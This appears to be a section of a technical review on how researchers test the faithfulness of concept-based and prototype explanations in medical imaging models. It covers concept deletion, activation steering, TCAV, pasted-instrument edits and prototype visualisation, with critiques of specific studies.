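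Both properties are matters of degree and can differ between concepts in the same model. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audited explanations of medical images that used concepts such as blood vessels, lesions and the optic disc. How well an explanation matched the behaviour of the tested system depended strongly on the concept, so a good result for vessels did not guarantee one for lesions.

### Removing a concept

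The most direct test is to delete the concept inside the model by setting its activation to zero. Researchers then let the model finish its calculation and compare the new diagnosis with the original. The test assumes that no other concept can take the deleted one's place and that the rest of the model still works normally.

Redundant concepts violate the first assumption. Suppose that two concepts both detect feathery borders and always occur together:

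score = 2 × A₁ + 2 × A₂ − 1

An eye with a feathery border scores 3. Deleting either concept lowers the score to 1, which still gives a fungal diagnosis, while deleting both lowers it to −1. A researcher who deleted one concept at a time and looked only at the diagnoses would conclude that the model ignores feathery borders. The researcher could see the effect in the scores here, but not in a model that used only the larger of the two activations.

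Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026) may have encountered this problem in *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained a concept bottleneck model to sort 508 colonoscopy images into three types of polyp using 62 concepts. They then deleted each concept in turn and measured the change in the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The changes ranged from −0.80 to +0.40 percentage points, from a baseline of 93.79%. The largest fall, from deleting the concept for necrotic or darkened tissue, equals only about four images, and its standard deviation across the five test groups was almost as large (0.75 points).

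Ji and colleagues conclude that the model spreads its evidence over many concepts. It might instead use only a few of them, or some might be interchangeable, such as "spontaneous bleeding" and "friable tissue that bleeds on contact", which they list separately. Deleting related concepts together would help distinguish these possibilities.

Deleting many concepts at once can also be uninformative, because a bottleneck model calculates its diagnosis from its concepts, and deleting enough of them will harm its performance whatever they represent. For example, *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes a test on ultrasound images that set every concept with a score above a threshold to zero. Performance fell steadily as the threshold was lowered and more concepts were deleted.

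Sparse features allow a similar test in a model without a bottleneck. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Mammo-CLIP, a mammogram model that can detect masses and suspicious calcifications (calcium deposits that may indicate cancer). Nakka ranked the features by their average activation in images with and without the finding. In several cases, keeping only about ten of the top features nearly restored the model's original area under the ROC curve. Deleting more than ten of the top features made it fall sharply.

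Wesp and colleagues also found that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of the performance of a full embedding. These results suggest that a few features contain most of the information, but they don't show which of the ten matter. Nakka's top features are also the most active ones, so deleting them removes a large part of the model's internal representation. Comparing this with deleting other features of similar total activation would show how much of the fall in performance was general damage.

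One of Nakka's features responds to the background of the mammogram and is active whether or not there are calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant regions. But a feature with the same activation in every image would add the same amount to every score, so it would not change the ranking of the images or the area under the curve. Deleting the feature would be a better test of whether the model relies on it.

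Results from one autoencoder may also not hold for another. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports the same causal test on 15 autoencoders trained on a model of astronomical data. The differences between training runs were larger than the effect one would infer from such a test. Nakka trained one autoencoder and used it for every experiment.

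Differences in activation are poor predictors of the effects of deletion. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026), a study of medical models that process images and text, used such differences as an initial filter to select 500 sparse features. For any given type of reporting error, most of these features had almost no effect when deleted. A high DOR also reflects a difference in activation between patients with and without a disease, so researchers should expect many concepts with high DORs to have little effect when deleted.

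The assumption that the rest of the model works normally is harder to check. Ji and colleagues call their deletions "functional probes rather than causal tests" because setting a value to zero can put the model in a state that no real image would produce. Deleting part of an image causes the same problem. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a remedy called ROAR, which retrains the model on the altered images so that they become familiar. Later work showed that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the right answer.

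Retraining a classifier without a feature tests whether the feature is necessary, rather than whether the original classifier used it. Sun and colleagues' prostate cancer classifier, for example, remained accurate after they removed the features for blur and tissue borders and retrained it, but the original classifier may still have relied on those features.

### Boosting a concept

Researchers can also add a concept to the model's internal representation of an image and check whether the model becomes more likely to report it. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* with a model that answers questions about X-rays and drafts reports.

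For each of 41 findings, the average difference between the model's internal activations in cases with and without the finding gave a direction. A new case's position along that direction predicted well whether the finding was present, with an average area under the curve of 0.873 for 17 chest findings and 0.895 for 24 bone and joint findings.

That shows only that the information is available inside the model. Mall and colleagues therefore took cases without the finding, added or subtracted its direction, and measured the change in the score (the logit) that the model gave to the first part of the finding's name. Some of their results are in this table:

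| Finding | Area under the curve | Subtracted | Added | Added at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 0.956 | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.832 | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Pneumonia | 0.843 | −3.82 | +1.09 | −0.57 |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 0.785 | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |
| Loose body in a joint | 0.999 | −3.89 | −3.75 | −3.70 |

Only eight of the chest findings and 11 of the others behaved as expected in both directions. Findings that were easy to read off did not always do so. The chest findings that passed had a higher average area under the curve than those that failed (0.93 vs. 0.82), but the bone and joint findings that passed had a lower average than those that failed (0.87 vs. 0.92).

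Mall and colleagues consider the other 22 findings dependable for detection and suppression, because subtracting the direction always lowered the score. But adding it also lowered the score for 21 of the 22, probably because the changes were large enough to disrupt the model. Even at the standard strength, the added vector was as long as the model's average internal state, and the researchers added it at every position in the text. They report no comparison with random directions. If random directions also lowered the scores, the effect of subtraction would be weak evidence even for the 19 findings that passed.

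A test that scores only the first part of a finding's name can't show whether the model was about to report "pleural effusion" or "pleural thickening", because both start with the same word.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) checks for general damage by dividing an intervention's effect on the intended output by its effect on the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the intervention was no more specific than general damage. For Harrison.Rad, this would mean checking whether adding atelectasis also lowers the scores for pacemakers and fractures.

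*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) used a different check when testing how 11 language models assigned cases to 17 groups of diagnosis codes. One of its four controls boosted a concept from the wrong group, which should help as much as boosting the matching concept if any push towards medical content is enough. Boosting the matching concept had a positive effect in all 11 models. The effect grew with the strength of the boost up to a point and then shrank, so testing only one or two strengths can be misleading.

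A boost can also have much less effect than a statistical association suggests. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the coefficients of sparse features in a fitted predictor with the measured effects of slightly boosting those features. The largest coefficients were typically more than 100 times the corresponding effects.

### Sensitivity along a concept direction

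Very small changes are less likely to disrupt the model. TCAV, the method that Kim and colleagues built on their concept vectors, calculates how the score for a diagnosis would respond to a tiny step in the direction of a concept:

sensitivity = gradient of the score · concept vector

TCAV score = images of the class with sensitivity above 0 / all images of the class

The gradient gives the rate at which the model's score changes as each internal activation rises. In the two-concept model it is (0, 2) for every patient, so the vector for B, (0, 1), has a sensitivity of 2 and a TCAV score of 100%. The vector for A has a sensitivity of zero. But the TCAV score depends only on the direction of each effect, not its size, so B would still score 100% if its weight were 0.01.

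TCAV assumes that the vector represents the concept and nothing else. Suppose that A often appears together with B in the example images, so that the fitted vector for A is (0.90, 0.44):

sensitivity = 0.90 × 0 + 0.44 × 2 = 0.88

Concept A would now have a TCAV score of 100%, even though the model ignores it. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues fit each one many times, typically 500, each time against a different set of random images. They then test whether the average score differs from 50%. This test can reject an unstable vector, but not one that mixes two concepts in the same way every time.

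To check TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched this. Fifty people tried to judge from maps of the most important pixels whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right only 52% of the time.

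They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For mild disease, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm typical of a more severe grade. This is consistent with the model's errors, since it often mistook mild disease for moderate disease, though a doctor might have dismissed the explanation as implausible.

### Pasting instruments into endoscopy images

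Another approach is to edit the image rather than the model's internal workings. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* when two explanation methods disagreed.

Their model classified endoscopy images as normal or abnormal. Concept relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through individual channels of the network, indicated that the model treated medical instruments as evidence for "normal". TCAV found no significant effect of instruments. Storås and colleagues cut insertion tubes out of some images and pasted them into others that had no instruments:

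| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal images | 0.943 | 0.783 |
| Normal images | 0.949 | 0.967 |

The model was therefore sensitive to instruments, which TCAV had not detected. The edited images support concept relevance propagation on this point, although the study is inconsistent about whether the two methods disagreed for the normal or the abnormal class.

Storås and colleagues suggest that TCAV's estimate of the concept direction was incomplete or skewed. Another possible reason is that the model did not represent instruments as a single concept. Most types strongly activated the channels that represented instruments, but bright white ones did not, and instruments marked with the number 20 pushed the prediction towards "abnormal". Opposite effects like these could cancel out in an average.

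TCAV's incorrect explanation was also the more plausible one, because instruments appear in both kinds of image and an endoscopist would expect them to be irrelevant. The five gastroenterologists who reviewed the explanations generally found that the TCAV scores matched their expectations. If Storås and colleagues had relied on that review, they might have accepted the wrong explanation.

The editing test also has weaknesses, because a pasted tube can cover a polyp and its edges may look unlike anything in a real image. Either could make the model predict "normal" for an abnormal image even if it had learned nothing about instruments. Pasting ordinary tissue of the same size and shape in the same place would show how much of the 16-point fall was due to the tube itself.

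### Realistic edits and overwritten concepts

Image generators can make more natural changes. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, trained one to alter chest X-rays until a classifier reversed its diagnosis. They had already found which of the classifier's internal units were associated with each concept from radiology reports. To measure a concept's effect, they ran the original X-ray through the classifier but gave those units the values from the altered one:

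indirect effect = average of (output with swapped units / original output) − 1

The swapped values come from a complete image, so they are likely to be more realistic than zeros. But a concept can show an effect only if the generator changes it, and mixing values from two images can still produce an unusual combination. The ten most important concepts for each diagnosis were the same as with TCAV, but in a different order. Changing randomly chosen units had little effect, so general damage probably doesn't explain the ranking.

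In *Beyond Explanation* (October 2026), Thapa, Quest and colleagues corrected a model's mistakes by changing concepts. They added a concept bottleneck to existing image models for ovarian ultrasound and chest X-rays. For each wrong diagnosis, a program ranked the concepts by their influence on the correct answer. It set the top concept to present or absent, then tried every combination of the top two, and so on until the diagnosis changed. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the corrected examples.

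| | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, original test set | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Ultrasound, second test set | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 57.0% | 59.0% |

The gain on the second ultrasound set is about eight more correct diagnoses out of 644 samples, so it could be due to chance. Thapa and colleagues say their method separates causal concepts from spurious ones. It does show which concepts can change the bottleneck's answer, but the program can also correct a diagnosis by marking a finding as present when the image doesn't contain it.

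The results also apply to the added bottleneck rather than the original model. On the first ultrasound test set, the original was right 89% of the time and the bottleneck 85%, so they gave different answers for at least 4% of the images. A doctor using the original model could not assume that the bottleneck's concepts explained that model's diagnoses.

### What a prototype's picture leaves out

Prototype models avoid much of this uncertainty because the weighted similarities are part of the calculation. When a doctor rejects a prototype in the keratitis model from Hangzhou, for example, the score falls by exactly the amount the prototype had added. This holds only if the model uses its prototypes for diagnosis, and *Deep Prototype Learning* notes that some models use them only in training.

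It is uncertain what made the image similar to the prototype. Most models show where a prototype matched by enlarging a coarse map of similarities to the size of the image. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this assumes the network has preserved the position of everything in the image.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the pictures can mislead. They trained ProtoPNet, the design that the keratitis model adapts, to identify bird species, then altered photographs with noise too faint for a person to see. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head correctly matched the head before the noise was added, but afterward it matched the stomach with an even higher similarity. The network still identified the species correctly.

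Their other experiment is more realistic for a clinic, where noise designed to fool a network is unlikely. They saved the training photographs of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files. After training, the networks' prototypes had close matches in compressed test photographs, but the similarities fell sharply in uncompressed versions that looked almost identical. The prototypes had become sensitive to traces of compression, and the highlighted patches did not show this sensitivity.

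The same could happen if one hospital compressed its images and also supplied most of the fungal infections. A prototype could then have a high DOR, a large weight and a convincing picture of a feathery border, even though it responded mostly to the compression. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that such flaws are harder to notice in medical images than in photographs of birds. They found that changing the training could make the networks more robust but less accurate.

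In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prototype depends on pixels outside its highlighted box. For each bird photograph, they found the prototype with the highest similarity and drew the usual box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then searched for the small changes outside the box that would lower the similarity most. If the box contained everything that affected the similarity, these changes would have no effect.

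| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.4% | 68.2% | 23.7% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 76.5% | 74.0% | 1.7% |
| TesNet | 81.6% | 75.8% | 3.4% |
| TesNet, repaired | 82.6% | 81.5% | 0.1% |

These are close to worst cases, because the search looked for the most harmful changes. To repair ProtoPNet, the program hides everything outside a prototype's region during training and penalises any change in the prototype's similarity map. It also covers random rectangles in some training images. The penalty makes training take about 40% longer, but TesNet needed only the rectangles, which add little time.

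Similarity fell less in TesNet, another prototype network. Sacha and colleagues attribute this mainly to TesNet comparing prototypes with the image by direction rather than distance. The keratitis model's cosine similarity also depends on direction, so its contours may be more reliable than ProtoPNet's boxes. Running the same test on corneal photographs would show whether they are.

An inaccurate visualisation can also make a model look worse than it is. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) found that imprecise patches can create "a false sense of bias", for example by including background when the model was responding to the bird. Methods that trace the similarity back to individual pixels gave more faithful patches.

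More recent designs restrict what each prototype can respond to. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses a separate program to outline parts of the object and ties each prototype to one of them. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) goes further by calculating each class's score as an exact sum of terms for individual parts and pairs of parts. Each term depends only on the pixels in the patches identified in the explanation. A doctor would then know that the model had responded to the edge of an ulcer, for example, but not whether its shape, its colour or image compression artefacts had mattered.

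Several prototypes may also respond to the same region. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), prototypes tend to converge on the most informative part of the image unless the design prevents it. A user could then see the same pattern three times on a screen and mistake it for three independent reasons. Four herpes prototypes have nearly identical DORs, and covering the region that one of them highlights would show whether the similarities for the other three also fall.

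### When a faithful explanation reports a shortcut

Concept relevance propagation correctly showed that instruments made the endoscopy model more likely to answer "normal". This is a fault in the model because, as Storås and colleagues point out, an instrument is not a sign that a patient is healthy.

The same is true of the model with two concepts. B is equally common in patients with and without the disease, but an exact explanation of a positive diagnosis would correctly show that B raised the score by 2, and a better explanation method would give the same answer.

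This kind of explanation is useful to developers, who can collect more varied images or retrain the model. It is less useful to a doctor during an examination, who needs to know whether the highlighted object is related to the patient's disease. Testing the model alone can't show this. It requires data from patients with confirmed diagnoses, preferably from a hospital where the suspected shortcut is equally common in patients with and without the disease.
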